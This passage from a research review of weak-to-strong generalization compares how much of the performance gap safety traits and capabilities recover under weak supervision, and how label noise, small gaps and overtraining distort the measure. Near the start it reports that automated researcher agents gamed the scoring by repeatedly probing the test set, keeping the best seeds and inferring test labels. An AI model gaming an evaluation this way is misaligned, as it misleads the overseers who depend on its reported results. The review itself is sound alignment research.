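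4. Adjust the student further so that its preferences are confident and reverse when the replies change places.
5. Repeat this 16 times and combine the results.

The second step closely matches the weak-label argument, because the supervisor only has to choose between two ends of a direction the model already has. However, the score of 0.93 is for the whole procedure, so it does not show how much the CCS direction contributed.

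Another method, which reached 0.75, trained the student on only half of the examples. It chose those whose weak labels were easiest to predict from the student's activations and best matched the labels of similar examples. This should remove irregular mistakes. But a supervisor's systematic mistakes are also easy to predict, so the filter could keep them and discard correct labels that conflict with them. The SciQ experiment suggests that students are most likely to copy systematic mistakes.

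All of these scores probably overestimate performance on new data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received the PGR on the test set each time. Sometimes they tried many random seeds and kept the best, or worked out a test label by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The best method, which reached 0.97, did generalize to mathematics and coding. A second method generalized only to mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's answers from before training, which were much worse for code.

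The method that brought no clear gain in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4 estimated which weak labels were wrong by comparing them with the base model's own preferences. It was separate from the CCS and data-selection methods, and had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiments. On production data, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that this was because they had the model choose A or B without reasoning first. The failure is therefore weak evidence about truth directions, but it does show that a method can depend on how clearly the base model expresses a preference, which a probe would not measure.

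### The missing test for safety traits

None of these studies measured probe accuracy and PGR together for truthfulness, honesty, harmlessness or refusal. The experiments on moral judgments by Xue and colleagues come closest. In those tasks, a model classifies short descriptions of behaviour, which it could do well without behaving well itself. The study also compared supervisors, so it can't show whether traits that are easier to read are easier to recover.

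A direct test would train one student on several traits, with supervisors of equal accuracy, and record three things for each trait: how well one probe predicts the correct labels, how well a second probe predicts the supervisor's errors, and the PGR. If separability determines success, the first probe's accuracy should predict the PGR. The SciQ experiment and the formula for PredGap both suggest that the second probe's accuracy would often predict it better.

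## Whether safety traits recover less than task accuracy

The claim that weak labels bring out safety traits less well than capabilities rests mostly on one comparison. Burns and colleagues recovered about a tenth of the performance gap on the human preference data behind ChatGPT, but often more than half on language tasks with their largest student models. The shortfall was in predicting human preferences, which reflect many things besides safety.

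Later experiments on single traits don't show a consistent difference between safety traits and capabilities. Harmlessness recovered less than some capabilities and more than others, and truthfulness matched mathematics under one method but not under two others. Privacy did not transfer at all, because labels contain no information about it.

### What the preference data measured

Developers train assistants with the help of a reward model, which gives each possible reply a score. To build one, they ask people to compare two replies to the same conversation, then train the model to predict the choice:

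P(second reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₂ − s₁))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two replies. If the second scores one point higher, the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred.

When Burns and colleagues had small reward models supervise larger ones on OpenAI's comparisons, PGR almost never exceeded 0.2, even when the two models were fairly similar in size.

A person may prefer a reply because it is more accurate, better written or safer, but the label records only which reply they chose. OpenAI describes the data as a mixture of several datasets used for ChatGPT's reward models and does not separate out safety. A PGR of 0.1 could therefore reflect poor recovery of safety, style, helpfulness or all three.

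The language tasks also included some moral judgment. One of the four ethics tasks is to judge whether an excuse is valid, and another is to judge whether a statement is just. Neither the plots nor the headline figure shows how well performance recovered on these tasks, because the plots don't name the datasets and the headline figure is a median. Even if all four ethics tasks had a PGR of zero, the median would still have come from the other 18 tasks.

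When the supervisor was very weak, performance gap recovered (PGR) was as low on chess, a capability, as on preferences. For a given supervisor, PGR fell on chess as the student grew but rose on language tasks. PGR therefore varied as much between two capabilities as between capabilities and preferences.

Differences in training explain little of the shortfall. The language students stopped training when they agreed best with held-out weak labels, while the reward models had no such stopping rule. But the rule raised PGR by only about 5 points on the language tasks.

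Stopping training at the ideal moment added only about 5 points on preferences, a third of the gain on language tasks. Models trained on language tasks often improved and then got worse as they copied their supervisors, while models trained on preferences seldom reached that better state in the first place. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor, helped substantially on chess and slightly on language tasks, but not on preferences.

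Still, generative fine-tuning and ideal stopping raise the low figure enough that Burns and colleagues consider the results on preferences competitive with their other two settings. They list the cause of the original difference among their open questions.

### Experiments on single traits

Later researchers separated some of the traits that preference data combine. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) and *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang et al., 2025) trained models to pick the more harmless of two replies. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) trained a model to write harmless replies.

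*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) tested whether students could flag unsafe prompts and write less toxic text. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied fairness, robustness and privacy. The table also includes the assistant that Wen and colleagues trained without human labels.

It also separates concepts a model could already represent, such as harm, from constraints on the model's training or the distribution of its outputs.

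| Study | Trait and measure | Models | Result | Concept or constraint | Capability tested alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Flagging unsafe prompts (accuracy) | GPT-2 small to medium | PGR 0.18 | Concept | Legal reading, same models |
| Ye and colleagues | Toxicity of text (automatic score) | GPT-1 and GPT-2 | PGR 0.63, recalculated | Concept | None |
| Jeon and colleagues | Harmless replies (GPT-4o's choices) | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | PGR 0.23 | Concept | Reviews, same models, different method |
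| Yang and colleagues | Choosing harmless replies (accuracy) | GPT-2 and OPT | A competing goal caused errors the supervisor could not spot | Concept | None |
| Yao and colleagues | Choosing harmless replies (accuracy) | GPT-2 and Pythia | Better supervisors gave better students | Concept | None |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Fairness (gap between groups) | Pythia, 14M to 410M | Student beat supervisor only when both had a fairness penalty | Constraint | Accuracy, same models and method |
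| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Robustness (accuracy on altered text) | Pythia, 14M to 410M | Student usually beat supervisor | Capability under new conditions | Accuracy, same models and method |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Privacy (text an attacker can extract) | Pythia, 14M to 410M | Student worse than supervisor | Constraint | PGR does not apply |
| Wen and colleagues | Safety of replies (reward model's score) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Higher than with human labels | Concept | Maths and code, same model and method |

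### Harmlessness, reviews and medical exams

Jeon and colleagues provide the closest comparison between harmlessness and capabilities under weak supervision. For harmlessness, a small Qwen model (the supervisor) labelled which of two replies was better, and a larger one (the student) was trained to make the preferred reply more likely. GPT-4o then judged the student's own replies, and the score is the share of comparisons they won. The supervisor scored 59.8%, the student 61.5% and the ceiling 67.0%, which gives a PGR of 0.23.

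To test capabilities, the researchers trained students to classify product reviews and answer medical exam questions. They trained some students on data like the supervisor's own, and others on data from reviewers or exam systems that the supervisor had not seen.

They also tried a method that combines three supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all three agree. Training then adjusts both the student's weights and how much each supervisor's labels count.

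| What the student learned | Supervisor and student | PGR, one supervisor | PGR, three weighted supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, familiar reviewers | Llama, 1B to 8B | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Reviews, familiar reviewers | Qwen, 0.5B to 7B | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Harmlessness, supervisor trained on harmlessness | Qwen, 0.5B to 7B | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Reviews, new reviewers | Llama, 1B to 8B | 0.11 | 0.75 |
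| Reviews, new reviewers | Qwen, 0.5B to 7B | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Reviews, new reviewers | Qwen, 0.5B to 14B | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Medical exams, another country | Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 7B | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Medical exams, another country | Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 70B | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Human-like style, supervisor trained on summaries | Qwen, 0.5B to 7B | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Harmlessness, supervisor trained on helpfulness | Qwen, 0.5B to 7B | 0.22 | 0.59 |

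With one supervisor and familiar data, harmlessness recovered 0.23, compared with an average of 0.42 for reviews. With unfamiliar data, the difference nearly disappears, with 0.22 for harmlessness and 0.25 for the five capability results. The weighted method narrows the gap on familiar data (0.53 for harmlessness against 0.58) and puts harmlessness ahead on unfamiliar data (0.59 against 0.55). A trait that recovers poorly under one method can evidently recover well under another.

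These averages are rough. The capability students were only linear classifiers trained on top of a frozen model, while the harmlessness students learned to write replies. On familiar reviews, the ceiling was also less than two points above the supervisor, so small changes in accuracy would change PGR greatly.

Human-like style is a fairer comparison with harmlessness because the researchers used the same models, training method and kind of score for both. With one supervisor, recovery was 0.41 for style and 0.22 for harmlessness. But style isn't a capability, and with the weighted method harmlessness recovered more than style.

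A supervisor trained only on helpfulness was about as useful for teaching harmlessness as one trained on harmlessness itself. The students may have learned what makes a reply good in general, and little about harm in particular. But the helpfulness supervisor's students also had three times as many examples. The study reports the same weak score for both supervisors despite their different training, so that score may not measure what each could teach.

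### Unsafe prompts and toxic text

Ye and colleagues tested safety with a classification task, identifying unsafe prompts. A small GPT-2 model scored 0.725, its student scored 0.750, and the ceiling was 0.863. This gives a PGR of 0.18. Burns and colleagues found PGRs above 0.2 on language tasks even with very weak supervisors, but they used much larger and newer models.

The unsafe prompts came from two existing collections, and ChatGPT wrote the safe ones. A student could therefore have learned differences in wording, as many harm probes have done, so the result may be weak evidence of how well the concept of harm recovers. Students also improved on a legal reading task, deciding whether a privacy policy excerpt was relevant to a question.

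For toxicity, the supervisor and the ceiling model trained on non-toxic text, and the student trained on what the supervisor wrote. An automatic tool then scored each model's writing. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. The paper gives a PGR of 0.373, but its own scores give

(0.259 − 0.222) / (0.259 − 0.200) = 0.63

The printed figure is the share of the gap that remained, so the student recovered more of the gap on toxicity than students did on many capability tasks in other studies. But some of the improvement may not come from the supervisor, because the larger model could have been less toxic before this training.

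### Harmlessness with a competing goal

An assistant has to be helpful and harmless, and the two goals sometimes conflict. Yang and colleagues tested how this conflict affects a student model learning harmlessness. They trained one student on 4,000 weak labels for harmlessness alone, and another on the same labels plus 4,000 correct examples of helpfulness. They then looked at the comparisons that the first student got right and the second got wrong.

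They were most concerned about mistakes that the supervisor could not notice. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%. Their measure is the share of lost answers that the large model knows and the small one doesn't:

deception score = lost answers known only to the large model / all lost answers

If the student loses 100 correct answers because of the helpfulness examples, and 30 of those answers are in this category, the score is 30%. Such losses appeared in almost all experiments, and the score rose with the gap between supervisor and student.

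"Deception" is a strong word for these mistakes, since the score doesn't show that the student was hiding anything. A more capable student knows more answers that its supervisor doesn't, so the score could rise even if the losses were random. The result still matters for the comparison with capabilities, because researchers usually test a capability by itself, whereas developers have to train harmlessness alongside a goal that can undo some of the gain.

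Yao and colleagues used the same harmlessness data to test a general limit on weak supervision. They prove that

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C√D

where D measures how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's, and C is a constant. A student can be much better than its supervisor only if it disagrees with the supervisor, but ordinary training reduces D. This limit applies to harmlessness and to film reviews alike, and nothing in the proof makes safety labels a special case.

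Larger students in these experiments also tended to be worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. A developer who uses a harm score to decide when an assistant should refuse could therefore have trouble setting the threshold, even if the student usually picks the less harmful reply.

### Fairness and privacy as constraints

The fairness experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues asked models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The measure of unfairness is the difference between men and women in how often the model predicts a high income:

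unfairness = P(high income predicted | man) − P(high income predicted | woman)

A student could not use this measure of fairness to correct individual labels. If 30% of the men and 10% of the women in a dataset had high incomes, a perfectly accurate model would have an unfairness of 20 points. A student that recovered the whole gap in accuracy could therefore become less fair.

When neither model was trained with a penalty for unfairness, the student was no fairer than its supervisor. When only the supervisor was trained with the penalty, both models became fairer, but the student was still no fairer than the supervisor. The student became fairer than the supervisor only when it was also trained with the penalty, which uses information about each person's sex. This last result shows that a developer can add a fairness constraint to training on weak labels, but it doesn't show that the weak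 labels caused the improvement.

Robustness behaves more like a capability, because it is accuracy on text that someone has rewritten, or altered to mislead the model. Students were more robust than their supervisors even without special training. One test changed the style of film reviews, sometimes by substituting Shakespearean words. When only the supervisor had robustness training, it scored 72% on these reviews and its students scored 75%. On deliberately misleading text, however, students lost their advantage when only the supervisor had this training.

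Privacy was the clear failure. The researchers trained the models on emails from Enron, then gave them the start of an email and measured how much of the rest the models reproduced.

| Privacy training | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 18% | 45% |
| Supervisor only | 14% | 44% |
| Both models | 14% | 26% |

The supervisor's privacy training limits how much any single email can influence the supervisor, but it does not protect the separate set of emails the student trains on. Larger models also tend to memorise more. The strong ceiling was no more private than the supervisor, so the student had no higher level of privacy to recover and PGR is not meaningful here. The published version of the study (Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) again finds improvements in fairness and robustness but not in privacy.

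The privacy result is good evidence that weak supervision doesn't transfer every property a developer wants. But it has no bearing on truth or harm, where the student model may already represent the relevant concept and the labels can identify it.

### Truthfulness and mathematics

Wen and colleagues compared truthfulness with mathematical correctness, using labels that a Llama model generated for itself. Their method has no weak supervisor, but a calculation similar to PGR can use the untrained model's direct answers as the starting point. Those answers were about 60% correct on TruthfulQA and 48% on judging solutions to school mathematics problems. Training on correct labels raised accuracy to 92.0% and 78.1%, respectively.

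The table gives the share of this gap that three sources of labels or directions recovered.

| Method | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's own coherent labels | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| CCS probe, no training | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The first row shows no shortfall for truthfulness. However, the truthfulness model had 70 billion parameters and the mathematics model only 8 billion. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method fell moderately short of correct labels on truthfulness, so the lack of a shortfall in the first row is partly due to model size.

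The second row is closer to weak supervision because the labels come from outside the student. GPT-4o may have made more mistakes on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong. Truthfulness can then recover less because the available supervisors share popular misconceptions, even if the student represents truth no worse than correct mathematics.

On a dataset that asks which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, training on the model's own labels gave 68.0% accuracy. Training on labels from individual people gave 65.5%, and the CCS probe reached only 53%. The test answers came from a majority vote of four people, but the researchers had no equally reliable labels for training. The human-label result is therefore not a true ceiling, and the 2.5-point gain may come as much from poor human labels as from good elicitation.

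The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 has the same limitation. Wen and colleagues trained two reward models, one on the model's own labels for 5,000 pairs of replies and one on Anthropic's human labels, then used each to train an assistant. A reward model based on a larger Claude model scored the assistants' replies. The two assistants scored equally on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

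This result is the opposite of what we would expect if safety traits recovered less than task accuracy, and the comparison used the same base model and method throughout. But the scores are relative to human labels, whose quality differs between subjects. Wen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's human labels were better for mathematics and code, which have clearer right answers. If its safety labels were worse, the label-free assistant could score higher on safety even if it recovered no more of the model's ability there.

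### How much of the shortfall remains

Ordinary training still falls short on the original preference data, but the shortfall is not specific to safety. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* found a similar starting PGR of about 0.2 on chat preferences, mathematics and code. If safety traits were generally harder to recover, PGR should have been clearly lower on chat than on mathematics and code.

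Harmlessness may recover modestly less than task accuracy under the simplest training. The largest shortfall in a single study is about 0.2, on familiar data, and a better method reduced it to about 0.05. For truthfulness, the main worry is a supervisor who shares common false beliefs. The results for fairness and privacy show that developers have to impose some constraints on the student directly.

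No comparable result exists for honesty. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can identify true statements, not whether it reports what it believes. The labels for Claude recorded which reply was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", so they combined honesty with two other traits. Researchers would need two things to measure how much honesty recovers: a supervisor that sometimes mistakes a lie for an honest answer, and a separate way to establish what the student believes.

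## Label noise, weak ceilings and the recovery metric

A safety trait can have a low PGR even if it is as salient to the student as any capability. Random mistakes in the test labels do not lower PGR, but they make PGR much harder to measure. Systematic mistakes, a supervisor that does little better than guessing, and training for too long can all lower it. Any of these could explain part of the low PGR on ChatGPT's preference data.

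### Random errors in the test labels

Suppose a model answers a share a of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a random share η of the test labels are wrong. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so its measured accuracy is

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a

The same formula applies to the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. Subtracting one score from another cancels the η term, and dividing one difference by another cancels the factor 1 − 2η, so PGR stays the same. The table shows what happens when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

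| | Correct labels | A quarter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 65% | 57.5% |
| Student | 72% | 61% |
| Ceiling | 75% | 62.5% |
| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | 10 points | 5 points |
| PGR | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 95% interval, 1,000 questions | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.21 to 1.19 |

To find the intervals, let ΔW, ΔS and ΔC be the chance errors in the weak, student and ceiling scores. Together they shift PGR by about

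[ΔS − (1 − PGR)ΔW − PGR · ΔC] / gap

The table assumes that all three models answer the same questions and that their results on individual questions correlate at 0.5. A wrong label reverses any difference between the models on that question but does not change its size. The numerator therefore varies as much as before while the gap halves, which doubles the width of the interval. Researchers would need 4,000 noisy questions to match the precision of 1,000 clean ones. If each model answered a separate set of 1,000 noisy questions, the interval would run from −0.06 to 1.46.

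Chance could easily explain one low PGR, but Burns and colleagues almost never saw a PGR above 0.2 on preferences across many pairs of models. The pairs presumably shared a test set, so their results are not fully independent, but something other than random test errors probably kept recovery low.

### When the ceiling is barely above the supervisor

When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, PGR is unreliable even with clean labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, a small Qwen supervisor scored 71.05% and the larger ceiling model scored 71.31%. The difference is about six of the 2,332 test comparisons, and each model's score varied by more than twice that much between training runs. Four ways of training the student on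 weak labels gave PGRs of 1.7, 6.6, −13.2 and 10.6.

On one harmlessness dataset, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was about 0.08 percentage points, or one comparison in 1,222. An ordinary student beat its supervisor by 0.82 points, so its PGR was about 10. Le and colleagues warn that PGR can take extreme values when the gap is small, and they also report gains in plain accuracy.

Mallen and colleagues dealt with the same problem by averaging the scores before taking the ratio. In the Qwen results on harmlessness, the three PGRs for ordinary training average 3.9, but the total gain divided by the total gap is 0.49. The table uses the second calculation for all of the study's ordinary students.

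| Models | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B to 8B | 0.61 | 1.17 |
| Qwen, 1.7B to 8B | −0.72 | 0.49 |

Harmlessness recovered better than helpfulness in both families, whereas a general salience deficit for safety would produce the opposite. But the average gaps were only about one to four points, so even these combined figures are imprecise.

A PGR above 1 means the student trained on weak labels did better than the ceiling model trained on human labels, so the "ceiling" was not the best the model could do. One possible reason is that the supervisor's labels were probabilities, which can smooth out random mistakes in the human labels.

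### How often annotators agree about harm

Two annotators who guess will still agree on some labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa also gives a rough estimate of label noise. Suppose two annotators each make random errors at rate η on a task with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The probability that both are right or both are wrong, and so agree, is (1 − η)² + η². Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (1 − 2η)². Testing models against one annotator's labels would therefore shrink the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling to 1 − 2η, or √κ, of its true size.

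The annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) agreed on whether prompts were harmful with a kappa of 0.55. By this calculation, about 13% of one annotator's labels would be wrong, and the measured gap would be 74% of the true one. The prompts were unusually difficult because the researchers drew them from those a strong safety classifier had misclassified.

Agreement varies greatly with the kind of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, overall agreement on harmfulness was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, but kappa was only 0.18 for the erasure category and 0.09 for pity. Agreement was much higher in *Code Red!* (2025), where three of the researchers discussed the labels and extended the definitions before rating how harmful models' replies to programming requests were. Their kappas were between 0.91 and 0.95.

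The figures below are for raw agreement, with no correction for chance:

- The two annotators for *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) chose between allowing, warning, reviewing and refusing, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases.
- In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual annotators matched the dataset's label for 88.1% of the original queries but only 72.6% of models' responses. The lower figure matters more for training an assistant, because preference labels compare responses.
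- Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave annotators a long written definition of each harm. Three annotators failed to agree unanimously on 23 of every 1,000 conversations for hate speech, 43 for harassment and 301 for non-violent crime. The collection has no hate speech category, so most of those labels were probably an easy "no".

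Labels are still noisy when models replace human annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of examples in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and predicts that people would disagree more.

None of these studies measured agreement on factual questions, so the comparison with factual tasks has to be indirect, using the ceilings. If a fraction η of the test labels is wrong at random, even a perfect model scores only 1 − η, so the ceiling limits how high η can be. The best ceiling on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons in Le and colleagues' study was 72.6%, so up to about 27% of those labels could be wrong. The ceiling for TruthfulQA in the label-free experiments was 92.0%, so at most 8% could be wrong. The actual noise rates may be lower, since models also make their own mistakes.

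Some harmlessness data are as clean as the factual data by this measure. In Yao and colleagues' study, a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters reached 92.45% on harmlessness comparisons. Noise therefore seems to depend more on the dataset than on whether the trait concerns safety.

### Noise that changes PGR

Noise in the training labels can lower the ceiling, which raises PGR. Suppose the supervisor scores 65%, the student scores 72%, and the strong model would score 79% if trained on perfect labels. PGR would be 7/14, or 0.5. If noisy labels lower the ceiling to 75%, PGR rises to 0.7 although the student is no better. A low ceiling therefore cannot by itself explain a low PGR.

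The effect may often be small. When *Paved with True Intents* replaced its original training labels with new human ones for the same prompts, its classifier's F1 on unseen data rose only from 0.800 to 0.811.

Biased annotators can lower the score of a student that judges harm correctly. Suppose 10 of every 100 test prompts contain harsh but legitimate political criticism, and the annotators mark all of it as harmful. The ceiling model learns this bias and matches every label. The supervisor is too small to learn it. It gets 5 of those 10 prompts right by guessing and 75 of the other 90 right, for a score of 80. The student applies the intended definition of harm perfectly but scores only 90 because the criticism is mislabeled.

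| Test labels | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | 80 | 90 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Corrected labels | 80 | 100 | 90 | 2 |

This is a mistake rather than a disagreement between content policies, because the annotators and the developer intend the same definition. Berlin and Swanda found such mistakes when they examined 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most of three AI models. People had flagged death threats with no identifiable target and criticism of public figures, although the written definition did not count either. Annotators also tended to file a conversation under one harm and leave out others that applied.

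A supervisor close to guessing lowers PGR because its labels contain too little information. Random errors multiply the labels' signal along the truth direction by 2a − 1, where a is the supervisor's accuracy, so the number of labels needed to find that direction grows as 1/(2a − 1)². Finding it therefore takes about 36 times as many labels from a supervisor who is right 55% of the time as from one who is right 80% of the time.

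When the supervisor is less accurate, the concept also has to be more salient for the student to correct it. In the ridge regression example, the limit on g_R / g_T was 0.375 for a supervisor with 80% accuracy, but it is only 0.09 at 55%. The same student could therefore correct a supervisor that is 80% accurate on truth and copy one that is 55% accurate on harm, even if it represented both concepts equally prominently.

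Burns and colleagues tried to improve poor labels by keeping only the 5–20% on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70–80%.

### Why systematic errors do more damage

A student can average out random errors because similar examples usually have correct labels. If 25 nearly identical requests each independently have a 30% chance of being mislabeled, there is about a 98% chance that most of the labels are right. But if the supervisor misreads this kind of request and mislabels 80% of them, most of the labels will almost certainly be wrong, and adding more would only reinforce the mistake.

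Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula for this limit in a simplified model. If d is the distance between the student's weights and the correct ones, weak labels pull the student towards the correct weights with a strength of at least

μd² − φd

Here μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the right answer, and φ is an upper bound on the supervisor's systematic bias. Random errors do not add to φ because they average out. The expression is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ, so the student is guaranteed to improve until it reaches about that distance. After that, the bias can cancel the pull. The result requires that the supervisor does better than guessing and that pretraining has already brought the student fairly close to the right answer.

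The same study tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models. Students gained more from weak labels at checkpoints where high-level concepts were more linear. This somewhat supports the idea that linear structure helps, but longer training alone could explain both the greater linearity and the larger gains.

In experiments on language models, Burns and colleagues compared types of label error by flipping just enough correct labels to match a weak supervisor's accuracy. In one version they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely even though every version had the same number of errors. Matching two traits on label accuracy is therefore not enough to make them comparable.

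Standard remedies for noisy labels did not help much, probably because they target random errors. Burns and colleagues tried a training objective designed to tolerate wrong labels and saw no improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made them harder to imitate early in training but did not improve final performance.

### Training past the best point

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, when students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often peaked and then fell within one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The students had not seen any example twice, so they could not have been memorising individual labels and were apparently learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes. When the difference in size was smaller, accuracy usually rose throughout.

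The type of error affects how soon the decline starts. Students began copying errors much faster when the longest prompts were mislabelled than when the errors came from a real weak model. With random errors, they often kept improving. If mistakes about harm are easier to recognise than mistakes about science, the harm student could end a fixed training schedule further past its peak, with a lower PGR.

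But overtraining explains little of the shortfall on preferences, where stopping at the peak raised PGR by only about 5 points. If the ceiling's accuracy is 10 points above the supervisor's, that gain is half a point of accuracy. Burns and colleagues add that the peaks may be slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student model can correct wrong labels before it starts to copy them. In the paper's artificial data, some examples contain an easy clue to the answer, some a hard clue, and some both. The weak model can use only the easy clue and guesses when that clue is missing.

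For harm, the easy clue might be alarming words and the hard clue a subtle sign of bad intent. The supervisor correctly labels requests that contain both. The student learns from those requests that the subtle sign also indicates harm, and can then recognise it in requests without alarming words.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student reaches a point early in training where it predicts the true answer for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In experiments, they also saw further training make the student worse, though they did not prove this effect. With 20,000 training examples and a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, the student became almost perfect and then got worse as it fitted the remaining labels.

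The standard training loss may be the reason, because each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gives to the label. Once the student gives correct labels a probability of 0.99 and wrong ones 0.01, 1 − p is 0.01 for a correctly labelled example and 0.99 for a mislabelled one, so one mislabelled example changes the weights as much as 99 correctly labelled ones.

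More data did not always help either. On modified images of handwritten digits, the student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points above it with 1,000 and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. Results varied by several points between runs, so this is only weak evidence that the student's advantage rose and then fell.

Yao and colleagues found a similar decline with harmlessness labels. Training for more epochs brought students closer to their supervisors, and GPT-2-XL fell below the 90.95% accuracy of the smaller GPT-2 model that supervised it, so its PGR would be negative at the end of that training.

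### Separating an artefact from a salience deficit

If harm still recovers less than truth or mathematics after the following checks, lower salience becomes a much more likely explanation.

1. Clean the test labels. Several annotators should label each example under definitions they have discussed, and then settle their disagreements. If PGR changes a lot on the corrected labels, the original errors were not random.
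2. Match the gaps. Choose models so that the ceiling is about equally far above the supervisor for each trait, and far enough that a few test questions cannot change the result. Report the gain in accuracy beside PGR.
3. Match the supervisors' error rates, and check how predictable the errors are. Training another student on random errors at the same rate would help here. If harm catches up with truth under random errors, the original difference probably came from the type of mistake. If it still lags, the student may represent harm less prominently.
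4. Compare whole training curves. A student that peaks high and then declines has a different problem from one that never improves.
5. Calculate a confidence interval that includes uncertainty in all three scores. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042 for a student with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009. This is better than a bare ratio, but the student's variation alone accounts for the whole margin, so the margin seems to treat the other two scores as exact.
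6. Use several ceilings. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the student with a strong model trained only on the limited correct labels available, which shows whether the weak labels were worth using at all. Le and colleagues tested students on datasets they had not trained on and compared them with two ceilings. Ordinary students were 6.37 points below a model trained on correct labels from the new dataset, but only 1.15 points below one trained on correct labels from the old dataset. Most of that shortfall came from the change of dataset and would have appeared even with perfect supervision.
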